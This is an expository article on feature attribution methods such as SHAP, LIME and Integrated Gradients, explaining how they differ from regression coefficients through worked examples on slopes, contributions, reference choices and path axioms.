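# Feature attribution methods: what they measure, how they relate, and where the comparison with regression fails

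## Background: models, linear regression and the questions a score can answer

A feature attribution method assigns a number to each input of a machine learning model to measure how much that input matters, either for one prediction or for the model as a whole. Well-known examples are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a program that predicts flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as support for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check that list against medical knowledge before acting. The same paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with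 either subject.

When a model is linear and its inputs are independent, such scores can be read almost like the coefficients of a linear regression. People tend to read them this way in other cases too, where it is wrong in ways that depend on the method.

The inputs of a model are its features, such as a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word. The vector x = (x1, …, xd) contains the features of one case. A fitted model f is a function that turns x into a single number, the prediction f(x), which may be a price, a probability of illness or the score of one class in a classifier. The outcome, Y, is the true value being predicted. Training fits f to a sample of cases with known outcomes. After training, f is fixed, and anyone with access to it can compute its output for any combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in reality.

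### The model, the data and the world

A score may describe the fitted function, the statistical relations in the data, or causes in the world. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call these algorithmic, population and causal importance. In their example, algorithmic importance concerns how much age affected the model's output, population importance concerns how important age is in the process that generated the data, and causal importance concerns how the outcome would have changed had a particular person been five years younger.

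The answers to these questions can all differ. Suppose a model predicts rain from the reading of one barometer and ignores an identical barometer beside it. The ignored barometer has no effect on the model's output, but its reading correlates with rain in the data as closely as the other's does. Moving either needle by hand does not change the weather.

A precise way to keep the questions apart is to ask what a score of zero would assert, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, propose. Their definitions include the following:

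- For the function, zero means that f does not change with the feature. This can hold for all inputs, in the neighbourhood of one input, or only in the sense that the slope at one point is zero.
- For the data, zero means that the feature and Y are statistically independent, either on their own or among cases that agree on all the other features.
- For prediction, zero means that the best available model without the feature has an expected error as low as the best model with it.
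- For causes, zero means that setting the feature to any value leaves the distribution of Y the same.

The ignored barometer is relevant to rain on its own but adds nothing for someone who has already read the other one. Even "importance in the data" can therefore mean two things here. Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which the definitions agree, and counterexamples for when those conditions fail.

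"The model" can also mean more than one thing. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes between how much one fitted model relies on a feature, the range of that reliance across all models that predict about equally well, and what happens when the learning algorithm cannot use the feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal interpretation needs assumptions that studies rarely state.

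### One prediction or a whole population

A local attribution gives each feature a score for a single prediction, while global importance scores each feature for the model's behaviour or accuracy over a whole population. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, a rare allergy may determine the prediction for the few patients who have it but barely affect the model's average accuracy.

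Some scores concern a model's predictions, and others concern its errors. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) reserves "feature effect" for how the prediction changes with a feature's value and "feature importance" for the feature's influence on predictive performance. The two kinds of score are easy to tell apart in practice because only those that concern errors require the true outcomes; the others can be computed from f and some inputs.

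### Linear regression

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results, usually together with a constant. Linear regression chooses the coefficients from data, most often by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The following model, the *linear example*, recurs throughout:

f = 3·x1 + x2

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation 0.5. The outcome Y equals f plus noise that is independent of both features. The prediction to explain is f(1, −1) = 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2.

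The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. A conditional expectation is the average of one quantity among cases that share a given value of another. In the linear example, cases with x1 = 1 have an average x2 of 0.5, because the correlation is 0.5 and both variances are 1.

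The coefficient 3 is the rise in the prediction when x1 goes up by one unit and x2 is held fixed. If we instead compare groups of real cases whose x1 differs by one unit, x2 also differs by 0.5 on average, so the average outcome differs by 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The gap is wider for x2. Its coefficient is 1, but a regression of Y on x2 alone gives a slope of 1 + 3·0.5 = 2.5, and most of that slope comes from x1. Both numbers are correct. The coefficient 1 is the change in the prediction when only x2 rises by one unit, and 2.5 is the difference in average Y between cases whose x2 differs by one unit when x1 is unknown. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed may be impossible in practice. For example, nobody can change a person's age today without changing the year of birth.

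Coefficients also depend on units. If a feature is measured in centimetres instead of metres, its coefficient shrinks by a factor of 100 and the predictions stay the same. A standardised coefficient removes this dependence by multiplying the coefficient by the standard deviation of the feature and dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the linear example both features have standard deviation 1, so the ratio of their coefficients remains three to one after standardising.

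R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for, or one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of Y. In the linear example, the variance of f is 9 + 1 + 2·3·1·0.5 = 13. With noise of variance 13, R² would be one half. Of the 13 units, 9 come from x1, 1 comes from x2, and the other 3 arise only because the two features are correlated. Those 3 units can't be attributed to either feature in an obvious way, which is the source of a long-running problem in statistics.

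Regression is still the natural comparison, since one fitted number per feature appears to settle how much that feature matters. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that people often prefer linear models because they are easy to interpret, even when they are less accurate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, say that practitioners debug a linear model by looking at each coefficient times the feature's value. For a deep network, they treat the gradient, the list of a function's slopes at one point, as the natural analogue of the coefficients. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the coefficient in a linear model a "clear, unambiguous measure of feature importance", and propose as an axiom that any global measure should reduce to the squared coefficient when the model is linear. They concede that this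 is debatable, and the linear example gives some reason to debate it, since for x2 one can defend 1, 2.5 or some portion of the shared variance, depending on the question.

Without linearity, even the coefficient is gone. The *product example* is the simplest case:

g = x1·x2

The model g(x1, x2) = x1·x2 predicts 6 for the input to explain, (2, 3), and 0 for the reference, (0, 0), the input used for comparison. Raising x1 by one unit raises g by 3 when x2 is 3, does nothing when x2 is 0, and lowers g when x2 is negative. A joint effect like this, which cannot be written as a sum of separate effects, is called an interaction. No single number summarises the effect of x1, and any method that divides the 6 between the two features needs a rule for the division.

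### The methods in brief

The table gives the main idea of each method. Several of them have variants that change the result.

| Method | Level | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Local | The slope of the prediction with respect to the feature at the explained input |
| Gradient × input | Local | The slope multiplied by the feature's own value |
| Integrated Gradients | Local | The feature's distance from its reference value, multiplied by its average slope on the straight line from the reference to the input |
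| DeepLIFT | Local | The feature's part of the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, traced backwards through a neural network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Local | The feature's part of the output score, passed backwards through the network with the same total at every layer |
| Occlusion | Local | The change in the prediction when something neutral, such as a grey square, covers the feature |
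| LIME | Local | The feature's coefficient in a simple linear model that imitates f near the explained input |
| SHAP | Local | The feature's contribution to the prediction minus the average prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known |
| Permutation importance | Global | The rise in the model's error after a random shuffle of the feature's values across cases |
| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | Global | The rise in error when a new model, trained without the feature, takes the place of the full one |
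| SAGE | Global | The feature's contribution to the model's accuracy, averaged over all orders in which the features could become available |

### From regression to attribution

Statisticians were arguing about the importance of variables in regression decades before deep learning. In 1980 Lindeman and colleagues proposed a measure, now known as LMG, that divides the R² of a linear model among its features. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) identifies LMG as a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. To show the size of the literature, the paper cites a 2015 survey of variable importance in statistics with 197 references, 24 of them also surveys, and a 2021 review of global sensitivity analysis (the study of how a model's output responds to variation in its inputs) with more than 350.

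Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in his 2001 work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes how he shuffled one feature's values relative to all the others and recorded the change in accuracy. The procedure doesn't use coefficients, so it can be applied to models that have none.

Explanations of single predictions followed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) explained each case by the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied gradients to image classifiers and displayed the result as a "saliency map" of the pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Bach, Binder and colleagues broke a classifier's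 decision down into contributions from single pixels in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

Most of the methods in use today date from 2016 and 2017. LIME and the first version of DeepLIFT both appeared in 2016. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) designed DeepLIFT to use differences from a reference instead of gradients, because a gradient can be zero where a feature still carries information. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced LOCO, which measures importance directly in terms of prediction, without assuming that the working model is correct. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues published Integrated Gradients, and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP and argued that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, share one additive form. In *Understanding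 Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) extended the approach to global importance with SAGE, which defines a feature's importance as the predictive power it contributes.

### Why there is no single correct score

Feature attribution methods can rank the same features differently without any of them being wrong, because they measure different quantities. Ewald and colleagues give an example using a data set of 731 days of bicycle rentals and 12 features. A random forest predicts the daily number of rentals well, with an R² of 0.90. Permutation importance and LOCO both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began among the six most important features, but in different orders. Permutation importance measures how much less accurate this forest becomes when the values in one column are shuffled.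 LOCO measures how much accuracy is lost when a new forest is trained without that column. A feature whose information is also present in other columns can therefore score high on permutation importance and low on LOCO.

Hama and colleagues trace the variety of methods to the many ways to change a model's inputs. The change to a feature may be small or large, the other features may stay fixed or move with it, and there are many ways to combine the results over changes and cases. Some of these choices depend on what the user wants. Someone who audits a lending model for discrimination may want a method that gives weight to a feature the model never uses, such as race, when other features stand in for it. Some researchers in sensitivity analysis consider the same property a fault. More data or computing power would not resolve that disagreement, because the two sides want to know different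 things. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote Hama, Mase and Owen as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance"; there are several definitions, and choosing any of them involves tradeoffs.

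## Slope and contribution

People who read attribution scores like regression coefficients usually confuse two quantities. A feature's slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed, or the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j at the explained input. Its contribution is the part of the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction that a method credits to the feature. Take a linear model f(x) = b + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd and let the average prediction be the reference. If μ_j is the mean of x_j, then

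slope of x_j = β_j

contribution of x_j = β_j·(x_j − μ_j)

In the linear example, the slopes are 3 and 1. Both means are 0, so the contributions at the input (1, −1) are 3·1 = 3 and 1·(−1) = −1. They add up to 2, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of 0. x2 has a positive slope but a negative contribution, because raising x2 would raise the prediction, but its value here is below average, so the prediction is lower than it would be if x2 were at its average.

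The contribution β_j·(x_j − μ_j) is also the SHAP value under marginal removal, which replaces unknown features with draws from their overall distribution. The value function v(S) is then the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. For a linear model, v(S) is b plus β_j·x_j for every known feature and β_j·μ_j for every unknown one. When x_j becomes known, v(S) changes by β_j·(x_j − μ_j), whichever features were known before. SHAP averages this change over all orders in which the features can become known. Since the change is the same in every order, the average is also β_j·(x_j − μ_j).

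Lundberg and Lee credit the formula to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for independent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that marginal removal gives the same formula when features are correlated. The correlation of 0.5 in the linear example therefore does not affect the contributions 3 and −1, although conditional removal would give different numbers.

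### Units and numbers of scores

A slope is measured in units of the prediction per unit of the feature, and a contribution in units of the prediction alone. Suppose a linear model of flat prices has a slope of 4,000 euros per square metre. For a flat 10 square metres smaller than average, the contribution of floor area is then −40,000 euros. Recording area in square feet would change the slope but not the contribution. The contributions of floor area and building age can be compared directly because both are in euros, but their slopes cannot be because one is in euros per square metre and the other in euros per year.

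A linear model has one coefficient per feature, but each feature makes a separate contribution to every prediction. For a thousand flats, floor area has a thousand contributions, positive for the larger flats and negative for the smaller ones, and over the whole population they average zero. Plotted against floor area, they lie on a straight line that crosses zero at the mean and has the coefficient as its slope. To get one number per feature, analysts often average the absolute contributions. In a linear model this gives |β_j| times the feature's average distance from its mean. For normally distributed features that is about 0.8 times |β_j| times the standard deviation, so it ranks features in the same order as the absolute values of their standardised coefficients.

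A linear model's coefficients and its feature contributions can happen to match. Chen and colleagues use the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 with feature means of 0 and explain the input (1, 1, 1). The contributions under marginal removal are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the coefficients, because every feature is one unit above its mean. The SHAP software library includes a tool that returns a model's coefficients as scores, but only for benchmark comparisons. Its developers warn that the tool "does not approximate SHAP values in a meaningful way".

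Slopes and contributions can also rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the prediction if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and only $1,000 into the second, their contributions relative to investing nothing are $105,000 and $10,000. An investor could use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, and the contributions to explain how much of the $115,000 came from each investment.

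Contributions can be a poor guide to changing a prediction. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) consider the model x1 − x2 at the input (1, −1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The slopes are 1 and −1, and the contributions are 1·1 = 1 and (−1)·(−1) = 1. Using the contributions as a direction would mean raising both features by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The contributions still correctly describe the input relative to the reference, since each feature's difference from 0 adds 1 to the prediction. Hui and colleagues instead want a pattern of ocean conditions that a scientist could alter to change a forecast, and they build such patterns from gradients averaged over the training data. When they nudged a physical climate model along the pattern for an extreme event, a strong El Niño or La Niña generally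 followed ten months later.

A contribution in a linear model predicts the effect of one change, which is setting x_j to its mean and leaving the other features alone. This lowers the prediction by exactly the contribution, β_j·(x_j − μ_j). In the linear example, x2 contributes −1, so moving it from −1 to its mean of 0 raises the prediction from 2 to 3.

### Which methods return which quantity

The plain gradient returns slopes. Saliency maps often show only the absolute values of these slopes, which hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. To make the maps less noisy, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose prediction at each point is the average of f over noisy copies of that point. This is not true of versions that take absolute values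 before averaging. On a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the coefficients, as *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) shows.

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion and SHAP return contributions. LIME returns slopes if its simple model uses the features' own values, and contributions if that model uses only whether each feature is present. Gradient × input implicitly uses zero as its reference, and its scores add up to the difference from the reference prediction only when the model is linear. In the product example, the slopes at (2, 3) are 3 and 2, so gradient × input gives 2·3 = 6 and 3·2 = 6. These scores add up to 12, twice the model's prediction of 6.

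The names for these two quantities vary between papers. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global", though both describe a single prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls slopes "sensitivity" and contributions "saliency", but elsewhere a "saliency map" is usually a map of slopes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves "attribution" for methods whose scores add up, at least approximately, to the model's output.

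### Gradient × input plus a remainder

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a large class of contribution methods differ from gradient × input only by a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. They assume three properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a fixed reference input.
- Zero for unused features: a feature that never affects the prediction scores zero.
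- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The proof splits f into simple pieces. Around any chosen point x0, a smooth function equals a constant, plus a linear term ∂_j f(x0)·z_j for each feature of an input z, plus a remainder R(z) that comes from curvature. By linearity, each piece can be scored separately. The constant uses no features, so it gives every feature a score of zero. The linear term for x_j uses only x_j, so by completeness x_j receives the whole difference between that term's values at x and x′. Adding the pieces gives

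score of x_j = ∂_j f(x0)·(x_j − x′_j) + score of x_j for R

When x0 is the explained input, this is gradient × (input − reference) plus a remainder. If the reference is zero, the first term is gradient × input.

The remainder can be as large as the scores. In the product example, choosing x0 = (2, 3) makes the first part 6 for each feature, so the remainder must total −6 for the sum to equal the prediction. With x0 = (0, 0), both slopes are zero and the remainder accounts for the entire prediction.

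To limit the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict every feature to values between 0 and 1 and add a fourth assumption, a Lipschitz condition. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than ε, their lists of scores for the input x may differ by at most L·ε, where L is a constant for that input and distance is measured as ordinary length. Let M be the model's largest curvature, or more precisely the largest operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives. Then

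length of the remainder's scores ≤ L·d·M / 2

This holds because any two points in this region are at most √d apart, so |R| is at most d·M/2. The Lipschitz condition then turns this bound on outputs into a bound on scores.

A linear model has no curvature, so M and the remainder are both zero. Every method with the three properties gives β_j·(x_j − x′_j), so two such methods can disagree only if they use different references. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion coincide on linear models when the reference is zero. They also found that these methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, and concluded that the network behaved almost linearly.

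For curved models the bound is often too loose to be useful. For g = x1·x2 at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), M = 1 and d = 2. SHAP with a single reference has L = 2, so the bound is 2, twice the prediction. The actual remainder has length about 0.7, since gradient × input gives (1, 1) and SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5). The bound also grows with the number of features, which may be in the hundreds of thousands for an image.

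The Lipschitz condition also excludes Integrated Gradients, because a tiny ripple in a model's output can have steep slopes. The function 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01. But its slopes are 10 and −10 everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients scores the features 10 and −10. The curvature gives a separate bound. Slopes at two points of the region differ by at most M·√d, so the remainder for Integrated Gradients is also at most M·√d.

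The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to these networks by smoothing the edges slightly. As the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the edges increases, so the bound grows without limit.

### Slopes and contributions in the Lorenz-63 system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared the two kinds of score on a system with known equations. The Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, has three variables:

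dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

The state moves around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Near the centre, a small change can determine which lobe it enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on new data. They applied seven methods to the network: the gradient, gradient × input, three rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values.

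They then calculated the slopes of the true forecast from the equations, without using the network, and used those slopes to build three benchmarks. The first is the slopes themselves. The second multiplies each slope by the current value of the variable, like gradient × input. The third follows Integrated Gradients, averaging the slopes along the path from the mean state and multiplying by the distance from it.

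At 500 sampled states, the seven methods and three benchmarks fell into three groups:

| Methods | Benchmark in the same group |
|---|---|
| Gradient | True slopes |
| Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation | True slopes × current state |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | True slopes averaged along the path × distance from the mean state |

Correlations between the gradient's group and the gradient × input group were between −0.08 and 0.02, but rose to as much as 0.35 when Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs. Correlations near zero are expected in this symmetric system because x and y are negative as often as they are positive, so multiplying a slope by them reverses its sign about half the time. The two groups of contribution methods differ from each other because of their choice of reference.

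The methods matched the benchmark for their own group well and the others less well. The signs agreed in 90 to 100% of comparisons with the matching benchmark and in 65 to 76% with a mismatched one. The gap was wider for the sizes of the scores, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching benchmark and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was a layer-wise relevance propagation rule that passes back only positive contributions. Its correlation with gradient × input was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the other two rules.

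The attribution scores agreed least with the physics where the network's forecasts were most accurate. For six of the seven methods, the scores were closest to their matching benchmark where the true system stretches small differences much more in some directions than in others. This happens mainly between the lobes, where the network's forecast errors were slightly larger. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow little inside the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still predict the next state accurately. The gradient method returns the network's own slopes exactly, so its mismatch with the benchmark means that the network responds to changes differently from the real system. Part of the pattern may also come from measuring agreement by the angle between two sets of scores, because an error of a given size changes the angle more where the true slopes are small.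 Higgs and colleagues describe Lorenz-63 as a best case, since large climate models have no exact slopes to compare with. Nobody has yet tested whether operational forecasting models show the same gap.

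## The reference and the path to it

A contribution is a share of the difference between two predictions, so its value depends on which prediction serves as the comparison. Without a reference, the scores would have to add up to the prediction itself. A model that outputs 5 for every input uses none of its features, so every score should be zero, but the scores would also have to total 5. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction.

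Sundararajan and colleagues compare using a reference to the way people assign blame, by imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause. A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so some value has to stand for its absence. Ancona and colleagues point out that this value is also a legitimate input. If black stands for "missing", nothing distinguishes a missing pixel from one that is really black.

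Linear regression also has a reference, but it is implicit in the intercept. Suppose the earlier model of flat prices, with its slope of 4,000 euros per square metre, has an intercept of 50,000 euros. This is the predicted price of a flat with no floor area. Relative to that prediction, the area of a 60-square-metre flat contributes 240,000 euros. If the average flat has 70 square metres, the same model can be written as 330,000 + 4,000·(area − 70). The intercept is now the average prediction, and the area of the same flat contributes −40,000 euros. Subtracting the mean from a feature, known as centring, leaves the slope and all predictions unchanged but moves the reference from zero to the average flat. A zero reference also depends on how people record the data, since 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures.

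### Common references

Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices of reference: all zeros, the mean input, samples from the training data, and a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. In the linear example with input (1, −1), a reference (r1, r2) gives contributions of 3·(1 − r1) for x1 and −1 − r2 for x2.

| Reference | Prediction at the reference | Slopes | Contributions of x1 and x2 | Total |
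|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), which is both zero and the mean | 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| (2, 1), a case from the data | 7 | 3 and 1 | −3 and −2 | −5 |
| (0, −2), another case | −2 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Average over all cases | 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |

Each contribution changes sign somewhere in the table, although the model, the input and the slopes stay the same. Averaging over all cases gives the same scores as using the mean input, but only because the model is linear. If its features had the same distribution as in the linear example, the product model g = x1·x2 would be 0 at the mean input but would average 0.5 over all cases.

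Black is a common reference for images, but contributions relative to a reference contain the factor x_j − x′_j, which is then zero wherever the image itself is black. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that the black pixels of a blackbird therefore score zero even if the network recognises the bird by them. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white reference. Another, called Expected Gradients, averages over references drawn from the data, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as a way to depend less on any single reference. Its scores measure something different, namely how the input differs from typical cases.

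Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a prediction near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. They also recommend that the reference contain no signal, which a near-zero prediction does not guarantee. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring a network's score for "elephant" to zero, but the result is still a picture of a microscope, and its features would appear in the attribution. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can represent a word with no importance.

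Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use the empty background. For DNA sequences they use either the background frequencies of the four bases or many shuffled versions of the same sequence, which keep its composition but not its order. A reference can also be another specific case. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives the example of two images, where the scores explain why the output changes from one to the other.

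### Integrated Gradients

In a linear model, the reference settles the contributions. In a nonlinear model, the slopes change on the way from the reference to the input, so a method needs a rule for combining them. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line:

1. Connect the reference x′ to the input x by the points x′ + t·(x − x′), where t runs from 0 to 1. All features start moving together and arrive together.
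2. At each point, find how fast the prediction changes as t increases. Feature x_j moves at the constant rate x_j − x′_j, so by the chain rule the prediction changes at the rate Σ_j (x_j − x′_j)·∂_j f, with the slopes taken at that point.
3. Add up these changes from t = 0 to t = 1 separately for each feature.

The result is

score of x_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope with respect to x_j along the line. In the product example, the line consists of the points (2t, 3t). The slope with respect to x1 at each point is 3t, which averages 1.5, so x1's score is 2·1.5 = 3. The same calculation gives x2 a score of 3.

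Completeness follows from the second step. The sum over all features is the total rate at which the prediction changes, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus its integral along the path is f(x) − f(x′).

This proof needs care for networks with ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) and whose slope is undefined at z = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when the steepness of f is bounded and f has slopes at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail for ordinary functions. For example, max(x1, x2) has a crease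 at every point of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined on that path.

Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because the scores should add up to the difference between two predictions. It also allows scores to be reported as shares of a prediction. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%. But completeness constrains only the total, so a method that always gave the whole difference to the first feature would also satisfy it.

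### Saturation

The function min(x, 1) rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat after that. Moving from the reference x = 0 to x = 2 raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the rise.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at x = 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2·0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2·0.5, since the slope is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half | 1 |
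| Occlusion | min(2, 1) − min(0, 1) | 1 |

The gradient correctly gives the slope at x = 2, where a small change has no effect. It is wrong only if read as an explanation of how the prediction went from 0 to 1. With a reference of 1.5, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would also give 0, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2.

Occlusion fails when two features saturate the output together. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a small network that computes min(x1 + x2, 1) for positive inputs. At (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features 0, while Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5.

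Gradient × input can also overstate a contribution. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1, where its slope is 1. Gradient × input therefore gives 10.1, while Integrated Gradients with reference 0 gives 0.1. Gradient × input also jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes the threshold.

### Cost sharing and the choice of path

Integrated Gradients applies the Aumann–Shapley rule, a cost-sharing rule from economics, to a model's prediction. The rule is named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* appeared in 1974. Suppose f(x) is the cost of a water system that meets the demands x1, …, xd of several towns, and all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual size. Each town pays its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand along this path. The reference is zero demand, and completeness means that the payments add up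 to the total cost.

Growth in proportion is only one way to get from the reference to the input. The derivation above works for any smooth path, so every path gives scores that satisfy completeness. For x1·x2, Lerma and Lucas point out that the two scores are the areas below and above the path. In the product example, the whole rectangle has area 6, and different paths cut it differently:

| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
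|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| x1 moves first, then x2 | 0 | 6 |
| x2 moves first, then x1 | 6 | 0 |
| x1 rises to 4, x2 rises to 3, x1 returns to 2 | −6 | 12 |

SHAP with a single reference averages over all paths that move one feature at a time. Here the averages are also 3 and 3, though the two methods often split interactions differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues cited a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to argue that path methods are the only ones with completeness, linearity, zero scores for unused features and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input receive the same scores. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can go up or down,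 so its scores can be negative, and paths that double back are also allowed. In the last row of the table, such a path gives x1 a score of −6, although x1·x2 never falls when x1 rises on positive inputs.

They repair the argument by also requiring that no score be negative when moving features from their reference values towards the input can never lower the prediction. Every method that meets this and the other conditions is then an average over paths on which each feature moves in only one direction. Integrated Gradients and single-reference SHAP are both such methods.

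Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to single out the straight line. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they should receive equal scores. Lerma and Lucas prove that this condition forces the two features to move together only when they share a starting value and an ending value. They construct a path method that follows the straight line in those cases, curves in others, and still meets the condition. Their example disproves the claim that the straight line is the only symmetric path, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it.

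*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closes this gap by requiring that scores not depend on units. For example, converting a temperature feature, its reference value and the model from Fahrenheit to Celsius must leave the scores unchanged. If every feature differs from its reference value, a change of units can turn the reference into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1), so the path must have the same shape for all such inputs. After this conversion, all features start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry requires them to move together along a straight line. Among methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and independence from units.

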